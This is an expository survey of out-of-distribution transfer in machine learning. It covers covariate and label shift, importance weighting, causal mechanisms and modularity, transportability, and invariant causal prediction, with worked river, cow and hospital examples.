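# Invariance and Causal Mechanisms as a Basis for Out-of-Distribution Transfer

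## What do covariate shift and label shift leave out?

Out-of-distribution transfer is the problem of maintaining a machine-learning model's performance on data distributed differently from its training data. It comes up when someone uses a model in a new setting, such as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model built at another hospital, or a biologist moves a wildlife camera to the next valley. The model's performance on the old data is evidence of how it will perform on the new data only if something stays the same between them, and much of the theory consists of proposals about what that is.

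Covariate shift and label shift are the two standard proposals about what stays stable when the data distribution changes. In the 2010s, researchers developed a third, that the stable thing is a causal mechanism, meaning the process in the world that produces the quantity one wants to predict. Two methods dominate this work. Invariant causal prediction (2016) is a statistical test procedure that looks for sets of variables that predict the target in the same way under all recorded conditions. Invariant risk minimization (2019) is a training objective that aims for a similar property in the features a neural network learns. Both are motivated by a kind of change that covariate shift and label shift do not describe.

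### Ordinary training, and the cows

In supervised learning, a model is trained on examples of an input x paired with a target y, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it, and must predict the target for new inputs. A loss function scores each prediction. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. The justification is that if the examples are independent draws from some distribution p(x, y), the average loss of a fixed model on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on further draws from p. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) presents this argument, which holds only when training and test data share one distribution.

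Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the danger in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. This rule works within the training distribution, where green does predict cows, but it fails on a cow standing on a beach. Background is an environment-dependent feature, meaning that its relation to the target changes with the conditions of data collection. Most papers call such features spurious.

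The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service found the cow in an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of two photographs taken at the seaside. One got only tags for the scene, such as "water" and "beach", and the other also got "mammal". The main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so the background at each location hardly changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it there and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the known locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The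 overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so a change in how common each animal is probably does not explain the higher error rate.

Vision models have improved a great deal since 2018, but tests still find that they depend on background. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted objects onto other natural backgrounds, and five object detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects per image. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images with a misleading cue, and all fifteen vision-language models they tested scored below random guessing (40.7%). They chose the images from GPT-4o's mistakes, so the scores don't reflect typical accuracy.

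*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 33 kinds of object placed on varied backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with some kinds hardly affected and others losing more than 50. But when the paper traced which part of the image drove each mistake on the ordinary ImageNet test, the background accounted for only 9.1% of the errors, and confusions between look-alike categories for 46.6%. Relying on a background cue causes few errors as long as backgrounds stay the same, so ordinary testing gives little warning of the problem.

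### Covariate shift and label shift

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs differs between the training distribution p and the test distribution q, so p(x) ≠ q(x), while the distribution of the target given the input stays the same, p(y | x) = q(y | x). For example, a driving dataset might contain 90% daytime and 10% night images, while the car will drive half its hours at night. This is covariate shift as long as what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change with the time of day.

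The correction, which Kimura and Hino credit to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000, is to multiply the loss on each training example by the ratio of the two input densities:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

It works by cancellation. The expected weighted loss on the training distribution is the integral of

[q(x) / p(x)] · loss · p(x) · p(y | x)

and once p(x) cancels, loss · q(x) · p(y | x) remains. Since p(y | x) is the same in both distributions, the integral is the expected loss on the test distribution. In the driving case each night image counts 5 times and each daytime image 5/9 of a time.

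Label shift is the mirror image. The distribution of the target changes, p(y) ≠ q(y), while the distribution of inputs given the target stays fixed, p(x | y) = q(x | y), and the weight becomes

w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. The disease looks the same on film in both months but is more common in January. If its true rate has risen from 0.1% to 5%, each pneumonia case in the training set should count 50 times and each healthy case about 0.95 times. Covariate shift would be the wrong assumption here because p(y | x) has changed. If a pattern on the film is 100 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, a patient who shows it has about a 9% chance of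 pneumonia in August and about an 84% chance in January.

Nobody has January's diagnoses yet, so the new rate has to be estimated. Lipton and colleagues observe that if p(x | y) stays the same, so do the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The share of patients the model flags in January is therefore an average of those two rates, weighted by the true prevalence. The prevalence is the only unknown, so solving a linear equation gives it. With many classes this becomes a system of linear equations, which can be solved when the model's confusion matrix is invertible.

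Both formulas divide by a training density, so both need support overlap, the condition that whatever occurs in the test data also occurs in the training data. If the training data contain no night images, the weight for night images requires dividing by zero, and reweighting daytime images provides no information about night. For label shift, the training data must contain every class that can appear later. Weak overlap also causes problems. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) explains that a few training examples can receive such large weights that the result depends almost entirely on them, and that the usual guarantees need the average squared density ratio to be finite, which often fails in practice. Theorists commonly assume more than overlap. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), for example,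 requires the ratio to stay below a fixed constant. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), which tries to avoid both assumptions, others allow an unbounded ratio but assume it is known exactly. Practitioners also damp the weights, for instance by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but improves stability.

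Whether a cow on a beach is a case of covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole image and the target is the name a human annotator would give it, p(y | x) is fixed, and the problem is missing overlap, because the training set has no cows on sand to reweight. If the input is a summary such as "mostly green", the probability of a cow given that input differs between photo collections, so this is not covariate shift. It is not label shift either, because photographs of cows have changed. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented conversation between two students, one of whom argues that ordinary training does so well on annotation tasks because p(y | x) hardly changes there. The students then discuss an X-ray whose target is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. That label comes from the patient's body rather than from someone looking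 at the image, and the relation between image and label can change even where overlap is perfect.

### Environments, causal models and interventions

Describing such changes requires more than a pair of distributions. An environment is one set of conditions under which data were collected, such as a hospital, a camera location or a year, with its own distribution of inputs and targets. Datasets seldom record environments. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was made by shuffling digits that different groups of writers had produced under different conditions, so that the training and test sets would be similar. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the evidence about which patterns hold across writers.

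A structural causal model describes how environments can differ. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation produces its variable from its direct causes and some independent noise:

variable ← f(causal parents, noise)

The causal parents are the direct causes, and the arrow shows the direction of the effect, since changing a parent changes the variable but not the other way around. Each equation is a mechanism. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, leaves the rest unchanged, and produces a new environment. Interventions need not be deliberate, so a new camera or a change in the weather can count as one.

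Worst-case risk is the largest expected error that a prediction rule has over a stated set of environments:

worst-case risk of f = max over environments e of (expected error of f in e)

This definition depends heavily on which environments the stated set includes. If it included every conceivable environment, no rule would have a finite worst case, because an intervention could rewrite the equation for the target itself. Earlier work on invariance therefore allowed only interventions that leave the target's equation unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this slightly by letting the size of the noise in the target vary within a finite range, but the target's mean given its causal parents must stay the same.

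### Rain, river and gauge

Their first example has three variables:

X1 ← noise with variance s

Y ← X1 + noise with variance s

X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2, and all the noise is Gaussian, independent and centred on zero. For example, X1 could be rainfall upstream, Y the level of a river and X2 the reading of a gauge in the river, each expressed as a deviation from its average. The rain causes the level and the level causes the reading. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20, and could be a calm region and a stormy one.

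Someone who knows both inputs has two estimates of Y. The rain gives X1, with error variance s, and the gauge gives X2, with error variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which comes to

(X1 + s · X2) / (s + 1)

with an expected squared error of s / (s + 1). The coefficients therefore depend on s. The table gives the best coefficients for each choice of inputs, and then shows what happens to the rule fitted at s = 10 when its user keeps it in other environments.

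| Inputs used | Best coefficients at s = 10 | Best coefficients at s = 20 | Error of the s = 10 rule at s = 10 | The same rule at s = 20 | The same rule at s = 10, X2 equation with its sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| X2 only | 20/21 | 40/41 | 20/21 (0.95) | 440/441 (1.00) | 77.1 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 10/11 (0.91) | 120/121 (0.99) | 8510/121 (70.3) |

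Covariate shift requires the distribution of Y given (X1, X2) to stay fixed, but when s changes from 10 to 20, its mean moves from (X1 + 10 · X2)/11 to (X1 + 20 · X2)/21. Label shift requires the distribution of (X1, X2) given Y to stay fixed. The distribution of the gauge reading X2 given Y does stay fixed, because X2 is always Y plus noise of variance 1. The distribution of rain X1 given Y changes, because it has mean Y/2 and variance s/2, so its variance goes from 5 to 10. Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the inputs cause the target, and label shift when the target causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Here one input is a cause and the other an effect, and neither assumption holds.

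Reweighting does not fix this. Even with exact covariate weights, a regression on the s = 10 data still gives coefficients of 1/11 and 10/11, because weighting an input more heavily does not change the best prediction at that input. The weights are also badly behaved, since doubling the variance of X1 is just enough to make the average squared density ratio infinite, even though the supports overlap everywhere. Exact label weights give coefficients of 4/43 and 40/43 and an error of 0.97 at s = 20, compared with a best possible error of 0.95. Ordinary training on the pooled data from both environments gives 1/16 and 15/16, a rule that relies almost entirely on the gauge.

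So far the damage is slight. Anyone who had seen only s = 10 and s = 20 would be right to prefer the two-input rule, whose worst-case risk over that pair is 0.99 against 20 for rain alone. Now suppose that an engineer replaces the gauge with one that measures the distance from a bridge down to the water, so that a high river gives a low reading:

X2 ← −Y + noise with variance 1

At s = 10 the two-input rule now has an error of (400 · 10 + 441 · 10 + 100)/121 = 8510/121, about 70.3. Always guessing the average level would give 20. The rule that uses rain alone still has an error of 10, because it doesn't use the gauge.

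The flip leaves the marginal distribution of each of the three variables unchanged. The label weights q(y)/p(y) therefore all equal 1, so a label-shift correction changes nothing, and covariate weights leave the coefficients unchanged for the reason already given. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a set of environments that allows any replacement for the X2 equation, including one that fixes X2 at a million, where the two-input rule's error is around 8 × 10¹¹. Across these environments, predicting Y by X1, with coefficient 1, is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk. Its error equals the noise variance of Y, whatever happens to the rain or the gauge.

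This safety comes with a larger error while the old gauge stands, eleven times that of the two-input rule. If future cases were a mixture of old and flipped gauges, the rain rule would have the lower average error only if more than about 13% were flipped. Dropping X2 also doesn't restore covariate shift in the strict sense, because the variance of Y given X1 is 10 in one region and 20 in the other. The mean of Y given X1 does stay the same, as the line with slope 1.

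That line is the equation that produces Y, without its noise. The changes in the example altered the rain's equation, the gauge's equation, or the size of the noise in the river's equation, but never how rain determines river level. The proposal is therefore to look for stability in the mechanism that produces the target, and to predict the target from its causal parents even when one of its effects predicts it far better in the available data. The example assumes this stability by allowing only interventions that leave the way rain determines river level unchanged. Whether real mechanisms also stay fixed while their surroundings change needs a separate argument, and a training method meant to find the rain rule must do so without labels showing which input is a cause and which is an effect.

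## Why would a causal mechanism stay the same?

The reason to expect a causal mechanism to carry over from one environment to another is a short argument:

1. Separate mechanisms produce the quantities in a system, and each mechanism sets one variable from its direct causes.
2. When circumstances change, the change usually alters some of these mechanisms and leaves the others as they were.
3. So the distribution of the target given its causal parents stays the same from one environment to the next, unless the change hits the target's own mechanism.

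The conclusion follows easily from the premises. The harder questions are whether the world consists of mechanisms that can change one at a time, and what justifies the word "usually". Economists discussed both questions decades before machine-learning researchers did.

### Autonomy and modularity

The economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to illustrate the problem in 1944. Someone who tests the car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the top speed, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the relation depends on every working part of the car, and a fault in any part can make the relation fail. The laws of thermodynamics and friction describe what some parts do regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo called such laws highly autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and said the pedal relation has very little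 autonomy.

His definition starts from all the structures that could describe the system in any practically conceivable situation. The larger the portion of those structures in which a relation holds, the greater its autonomy. Autonomy therefore depends on which changes count as conceivable.

Haavelmo then considered a system of several equations and its solved form, in which each variable is a function of quantities outside the system. Both versions describe the existing data equally well. If a change in the world replaces one of the original equations, the others still hold by definition, but the whole solved form generally changes. He called a relation that combines several others confluent, and noted that it never has more autonomy than the relations it came from. The rule that predicts the river's level from rain and gauge together is confluent because its coefficients depend on both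 the river's equation and the gauge's.

A good fit doesn't distinguish autonomous relations from others. In one of Haavelmo's examples, the demand for a good depends on its price and on people's income, both divided by the cost of living. If all three quantities happened to follow regular paths during the years on record, a simple equation in the three may fit those years very well without being a demand function. The equation breaks down once any of them takes a different path. Haavelmo called finding autonomous relations an art that takes factual knowledge and good guesses about how reality works.

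*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) describes a framework that evolved from Haavelmo's insight, in which the intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x. Modularity is the assumption that every other equation stays the same. The assumption covers every equation in the model, whereas Haavelmo expected economists to argue for autonomy one relation at a time. Anyone who uses a structural causal model to predict the effects of interventions assumes modularity.

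Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, applied the idea to machine learning and added an assumption, the independence of mechanism and input, under which p(effect | cause) contains no information about p(cause), and vice versa. If the mechanism changes, there is no reason to expect the distribution of the cause to change at the same time. They find this plausible for natural processes that work the same way whatever goes into them. Their example is predicting splicing, a step in how cells process genes, from DNA sequences. Species differ in their sequences, but the basic splicing machinery may have stayed much the same through evolution, so a causal model learned in one species might work in another.

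"No reason to believe" makes a stable mechanism the default guess when nothing is known about the change, but gives no estimate of how often that guess is wrong.

The independence assumption has a testable consequence. If p(cause) contains no information about p(effect | cause), then extra unlabeled inputs should not help a model that predicts an effect from its cause. They may help a model that predicts a cause from its effect, because p(effect) and p(cause | effect) both depend on the mechanism and on the distribution of the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues reported that results from three earlier studies support this prediction. Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, later studied the same asymmetry for a deterministic relation. This evidence concerns what one distribution reveals about another within a single environment, so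 it only indirectly supports the idea that a mechanism stays the same in a new environment.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Covariate shift and label shift both follow from this picture when there are only two variables. For any cause and effect,

p(cause, effect) = p(cause) · p(effect | cause)

and the argument says that the two factors can change separately. What this means for a model depends on whether its input is the cause or the effect.

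| What changes | The input causes the target | The target causes the input |
|---|---|---|
| Only the distribution of the cause | p(x) changes and p(y given x) stays fixed: covariate shift | p(y) changes and p(x given y) stays fixed: label shift |
| Only the mechanism | p(y given x) changes | p(x given y) changes |

Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the input causes the target, and anticausal when the target causes the input. Their example of anticausal prediction is recognizing handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the movements that produce the image.

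They illustrate the difference with X = Y + noise, where Y is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the noise evenly between 0 and 2. The average of X given Y is then Y + 1 for every Y. The best guess of Y given X is X/2 when X is below 2, X − 1 when X is between 2 and 10, and X/2 + 4 above that. If Y later ranges only from 0 to 4, the rule for predicting X from Y doesn't change, but the best guess of Y at X = 5 drops from 4 to 3.5. In the anticausal direction, the prediction rule depends on how common each value of the target is, so it is safer to model p(x | y) and then apply Bayes' rule with the new p(y).

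Even in the causal direction, a fixed p(y | x) doesn't guarantee that an old model will keep working. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a method trained on limited data may produce a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were common but badly where the new inputs are.

With several inputs, the causal direction can differ between inputs. If a change from outside the system acts on inputs, assuming covariate shift for all the inputs amounts to assuming that none of the changed ones is an effect of the target. This assumption failed for the gauge, because the gauge was an effect of the river's level and an engineer changed it.

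The causal direction is less obvious for labeled photographs. "Invariant Risk Minimization" by Arjovsky and colleagues closes with a conversation in which a student named Irma recalls a lecture where Schölkopf described digit recognition as anticausal. Her friend Eric disagrees, arguing that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal because the label is a human annotator's response to the pixels and the model imitates that response. He adds that several people often label the same image, which makes the label nearly a deterministic function of the image.

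Eric and Irma are talking about different targets. The digit the writer meant comes before the image, and the digit the annotator typed comes after it. The two nearly always agree, so the choice matters only for ambiguous images. Suppose writers who mean 7 produce a certain scrawl three times as often as writers who mean 1. If the two digits are equally common, the probability that the writer meant 7 is 75%. If 1s become ten times as common as 7s, it falls to 3/13, or 23%, while annotators who see only the scrawl may go on labeling it as before. If the scrawl were a million times as likely from writers who mean 7, the probability would stay above 99.99% in both cases. So p(y | x) can be almost stable even when the problem is anticausal, provided that the input leaves little doubt about the label.

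Eric's account also assumes that the annotation process is the same in every environment. If another team labels the new images under different instructions, this changes the mechanism that produces the target. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that invariance methods are more useful in problems where the goal is to recover the causes behind the pixels, and where p(y | x) is more likely to vary.

### How much has to stay the same

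"The mechanism stays the same" can mean several things, and different methods assume different ones. The strongest version concerns the whole conditional distribution. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the paper that introduced invariant causal prediction, require that

Y = g(parents, noise)

in every environment, with the same function g and the same distribution of the noise, and with the noise independent of the parents. The inputs may otherwise have any distribution. This is equivalent to requiring that the distribution of Y given its parents be identical everywhere.

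They prove that the causal parents of Y in a linear structural causal model meet this requirement when no intervention acts on Y. In that case, the equation for Y has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment, which is the requirement. The proof relies entirely on modularity, the assumption that interventions on other variables leave the equation for Y unchanged, and the theorem gives no independent reason to believe that assumption.

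A weaker version requires only that the expected value of Y given its parents be the same everywhere, while the scatter around it can change. The best prediction under squared error then stays the same, because it is the conditional mean, but estimates of how wrong that prediction may be can fail in a new environment. In the river example, a 95% interval around the rain-based prediction, calibrated in the calm region, would contain the true level only about 83% of the time in the stormy one.

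Arjovsky and colleagues' condition lies in between, since it requires both a fixed mean and bounded noise. They need the bound because the noise in Y sets a minimum error for any rule. If the noise could grow without limit, every rule would have infinite worst-case risk, and comparing worst cases would be pointless. They note that one can drop the bound by measuring each environment's error against its own baseline.

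These distinctions disappear for a yes-or-no target, because the mean of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability of a 1, and that probability fixes the whole distribution, including the variance. The distinctions matter for quantities such as river levels and prices, where the noise often changes even though the average relation does not.

### Carrying a result from Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from a statement of exactly which mechanisms differ between two populations. They then study transportability, which is whether a causal effect measured by experiment in one population can be transferred to the other, where only observation is possible.

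Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in each age group Z. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The causal diagram has arrows from age to treatment, because older people tend to seek treatment more often, and from both age and treatment to the outcome. They add a square node S, which stands for whatever makes the two cities' age distributions differ, and draw an arrow from it to age. They call the result a selection diagram. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the populations, and the absence of an arrow means that it is the same. They draw no arrow from S to the outcome because they assume that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

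The effect in New York, marked with an asterisk, is an average over the age groups:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P\*(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x))

Giving someone a treatment doesn't change their age, so the last factor is just P\*(z), the age distribution of New York. Since S reaches the outcome only through age, the age-specific effect in New York equals the one in Los Angeles. Substituting both gives the transport formula:

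P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial in Los Angeles and the second from a New York census. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones in both cities, and that younger people make up 70% of the population in Los Angeles and 40% in New York. The treatment would then cure 68% of patients in Los Angeles and 56% in New York. The rates differ because the age mix differs, while the mechanism for the outcome is the same in both cities.

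Now suppose that the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency has no effect on treatment or outcome and only correlates with age, which nobody measured. If proficiency differs between the cities because New Yorkers learn the language younger, while the age distributions are the same, the researchers should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. They can't distinguish these explanations using the recorded data, so they need outside knowledge to choose the correct formula. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion rather than a statistical one. They also admit that identifying which mechanisms two populations share requires more knowledge than the causal diagram of one population. If S pointed to every variable, nothing from the trial would carry over.

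A selection diagram represents a change in a variable's noise and a change in its equation the same way, with an arrow from S. The diagrams therefore use the strongest version of invariance, in which the whole conditional distribution stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the theory for not separating the two kinds of change, because a function may stay the same while the noise around it differs.

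### When a cause goes unobserved

The language example fails because an unmeasured cause, age, affects the outcome. The same problem arises in ordinary prediction. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, split the causal parents of Y into an observed part C and an unobserved part U. By the law of total probability, the distribution of Y given the observed parents in environment e is

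p_e(y | c) = ∫ p(y | c, u) · p_e(u | c) du

The first factor under the integral is the target's mechanism, which by assumption is the same in every environment. The second factor is the distribution of the hidden cause given the observed causes, which may differ between environments. The average can therefore change even if the mechanism doesn't. It is guaranteed to stay the same if the second factor is also the same in every environment.

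In the running example, Y = C + U + noise, where C is observed and U is hidden, and a third variable, X = U − C + noise, is a proxy for U. All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best rule that uses only C predicts Y by C, with an expected squared error of 2. If the mean of U rises by 4 in a new environment, the predictions are too low by 4 on average and the error becomes 18. If C and U instead became correlated in the new environment, the coefficient on C would be wrong.

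Adding the proxy gives the rule 1.5 · C + 0.5 · X, which lowers the error to 1.5 in the original environment and to 5.5 after the rise in U. X isn't a cause of Y, but it carries information about the missing cause. If the measurement of X gains extra noise of variance 16, the rule with the proxy again has an error of 5.5, while the rule that uses only C stays at 2. Zuo and Wang's simulations, which fit the rules to pooled data from many environments, also show that neither set of inputs is best under every shift when a direct cause is missing.

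A hidden cause can also go unnoticed for a long time. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset it accounts for. A factor with a large potential influence has no factual influence in data where it never varied. The road in his speed tests was always flat, so the data would not show the effect of hills. If a hidden cause is constant across all the training environments, the observed parents will predict the target in the same way in each of them, and then fail in the first environment where the hidden cause is different.

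Predicting from indirect causes instead of direct ones can also break invariance, as Peters and colleagues note. For example, predicting flood damage from rainfall relies on how rainfall affects the river's level. A new dam will change that relationship and make the prediction wrong, even though high water still damages houses in the same way.

### Can mechanisms change one at a time?

The derivations so far assume modularity, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects. In *Modularity*, she argues against Pearl, James Woodward, Daniel Hausman and others that there can be causality without modularity, and according to her subtitle, modularity generally does fail. Haavelmo's car can illustrate how this might happen. The width of the cylinders affects both the engine's power and the friction on its pistons. Separate equations for power and friction could both be correct causal descriptions,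 but a mechanic who rebores the cylinders changes both equations at once.

A defender of modularity can reply that cylinder width should be a variable in the model. Width is then a common parent of power and friction, and reboring the cylinders is an intervention on width that leaves both equations intact. This works in principle, but it helps prediction only if someone has measured the width. Otherwise, width is a hidden parent of the kind just described.

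Hausman and Woodward (1999) defend the causal Markov condition, which states that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect. They argue that anyone who thinks of causes as means of changing their effects must accept this condition. Cartwright replied that their premise was really about a test for whether a relation is causal, and that their proof was invalid. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward conceded gaps in the argument and reconstructed it, but did not accept all of her criticisms.

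Even if Woodward is right, the case for transfer is incomplete. His view that causes are means of manipulating their effects requires only that some possible intervention change the cause without changing the effect's mechanism. For a model to transfer to another hospital, the actual differences between the two hospitals must also leave that mechanism unchanged. Hospitals can differ in their patients, equipment, staff and coding rules all at once, and nobody chose these differences to isolate a single mechanism. If Cartwright is right, transfer is even harder to justify, because even a careful change to one part may disturb others. We can only learn from data how often the relation between inputs and target changes.

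The argument can also fail when a mechanism changes because of its own input, a case Haavelmo discussed. A shopper has a plan for how much to buy at each possible price. A price change puts the shopper in a new situation, where they may see things differently and make a new plan. A curve through the recorded prices and purchases then matches none of the plans and doesn't predict the response to the next price change. This violates the independence of mechanism and input, since the price helps determine the rule by which the shopper responds to prices. Haavelmo's remedy was to add variables, such as the shopper's previous position or a whole history of positions, until a fixed relation reappeared. He thought economists could find out whether this would work only by trying it.

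## What does invariant causal prediction guarantee?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses statistical tests to search for a stable relation between a target and its inputs. It assumes that the target's causal parents predict it in the same way in every environment, so a set of inputs that doesn't do so can't be the set of parents. ICP takes data from several environments, discards every set of inputs whose relation to the target differs between environments, and names as causes the inputs that appear in all the remaining sets. Peters and colleagues prove that this procedure rarely names a variable that is not a cause, but their theorem does not limit the error of a prediction in a new environment.

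### Testing every set of inputs

The user supplies a target Y, some inputs, and a label that shows which environment each observation came from. The user doesn't need to know how the environments differ or which variables an intervention changed. The basic version of ICP assumes that for some set S\* of inputs,

Y = constant + a weighted sum of the inputs in S\* + noise

where the constant, the weights and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the inputs in S\*. The procedure has two steps:

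1. For each subset S of the inputs, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that S has this property, at a significance level α such as 5%.
2. Output the variables that belong to every subset the test did not reject.

In the original river example, the river's own noise is larger in the stormy region, so with enough data ICP would reject every subset, including rain alone. Suppose instead that the river's noise has variance 10 in both regions and only the variance of the rain changes, from 10 to 20. With unlimited data, the tests then give the following results.

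| Inputs in the subset | Best coefficients, calm region | Best coefficients, stormy region | Residual variance, calm | Residual variance, stormy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 20 | 30 | fails |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | passes |
| Gauge | 20/21 | 30/31 | 0.952 | 0.968 | fails |
| Rain and gauge | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 0.909 | 0.909 | passes |

The subset containing rain and the gauge passes the invariance test because neither the gauge nor the river's noise differs between the regions. Rain is the only variable in both passing subsets, so ICP outputs rain.

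The gauge alone violates invariance only slightly. A test that compared just the two regions' coefficients would need about 2,500 observations from each region to detect the difference 80% of the time. With a few hundred, it would usually miss it, and the subsets that pass would be rain alone, gauge alone, and the two together. No variable belongs to all three, so ICP would output the empty set, which is uninformative but not wrong.

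### Two versions of the test

Peters and colleagues offer two ways to carry out step 1. Both check only whether the coefficients and the residual variance are the same across environments, which is a weaker requirement than identical noise distributions. The true set still passes, but some sets that a stricter test would reject may pass too.

Method I takes each environment e in turn. It fits a least-squares regression on the data from all the other environments, using the inputs in S, and then predicts Y in environment e. Let D be the list of prediction errors. If S has the same coefficients and the same Gaussian noise everywhere, then

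Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D / (σ̂² · n)

follows an F distribution with n and m − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, a result by the economist Gregory Chow from 1960. Here n is the number of observations in e, m the number in the other environments, |S| the number of inputs in the subset, and σ̂² the noise variance estimated from the other environments. The matrix Σ is the identity matrix, which represents the noise in the new observations, plus a term for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. A large value means that the errors are bigger than noise and estimation can explain. Method I rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments. The division compensates for running one test per environment.

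Method II fits a single regression to the pooled data. For each environment, it compares the residuals inside that environment with those outside it, using a t-test for equal means and an F-test for equal variances, and corrects for the number of environments. It then doubles the smaller of the two p-values and rejects S if the result is below α. The method is faster and extends easily to binary targets through logistic regression, but it is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

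Method II can miss differences that Method I finds. Suppose two regions have the same rain, the same river and the same number of observations, but in one region the gauge reads high when the river is low. In the pooled data the gauges' opposite relationships to the river cancel, so regressing the river's level on the gauge gives a coefficient of zero. The residuals are then the river's level, with variance 20 in both regions, so Method II can't reject the gauge however much data it has. Method I fits a coefficient of 20/21 in one region, and its errors in the other have a variance of about 77 instead of the 0.95 expected under invariance. Method II's miss doesn't lead to a false claim, because accepting too many subsets can only shrink the output.

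### The theorem

Suppose that S\* has the invariance property, and that the test is valid, meaning that it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. Then

P(output ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α

so the output contains no variable from outside S\*, except with probability α or less. The proof is short:

1. The hypothesis that S\* has the property is true, so the test rejects S\* with probability at most α.
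2. If the test doesn't reject S\*, then S\* is one of the subsets whose common variables ICP outputs.
3. A variable that belongs to all of those subsets belongs to S\* in particular.

ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests, even if it tests a million, because its guarantee depends only on the test of S\*. If that test accepts S\*, errors in testing the other subsets can change how many variables the output contains, but they can't add one from outside S\*.

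The proof holds for every set with the invariance property, whether or not its members are causes of Y. The causal interpretation comes from the earlier result that the parents of Y have this property as long as no intervention acts on Y. So at α = 5%, the probability that every variable in the output is a direct cause of Y is at least 95%.

ICP also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each subset that passes, it computes an interval for each coefficient from the pooled data, then takes the union of each coefficient's intervals across subsets. The final intervals cover all the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α, because they can fail to do so only if the test rejects S\* or the intervals computed for S\* miss a true coefficient, and each of these has probability at most α.

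This guarantee does not bound prediction error. An empty output always satisfies the theorem but doesn't help predict the river. If the output contains only some of the parents, a regression on it can fail in a new environment, just as it can when a parent is unobserved. Even a regression on all the parents transfers only if the new environment leaves the target's mechanism unchanged. The parents do have an optimality property under worst-case risk, but that is a separate result with its own assumptions.

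Peters and colleagues tested ICP's error control on simulated linear models, using 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each. ICP kept the rate of false claims at or below 5%, while the rate for every competing method reached 40% or more. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of parents. It had the highest success rate in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

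### Which environments reveal the parents

With data from a single environment, ICP can't identify any variables, even if the data are unlimited. ICP selects only variables that belong to every invariant subset, and the empty subset is invariant because Y has only one distribution. Adding environments can rule out subsets that were invariant, but can't make any other subset invariant. The set of variables that ICP could identify with unlimited data therefore grows or stays the same.

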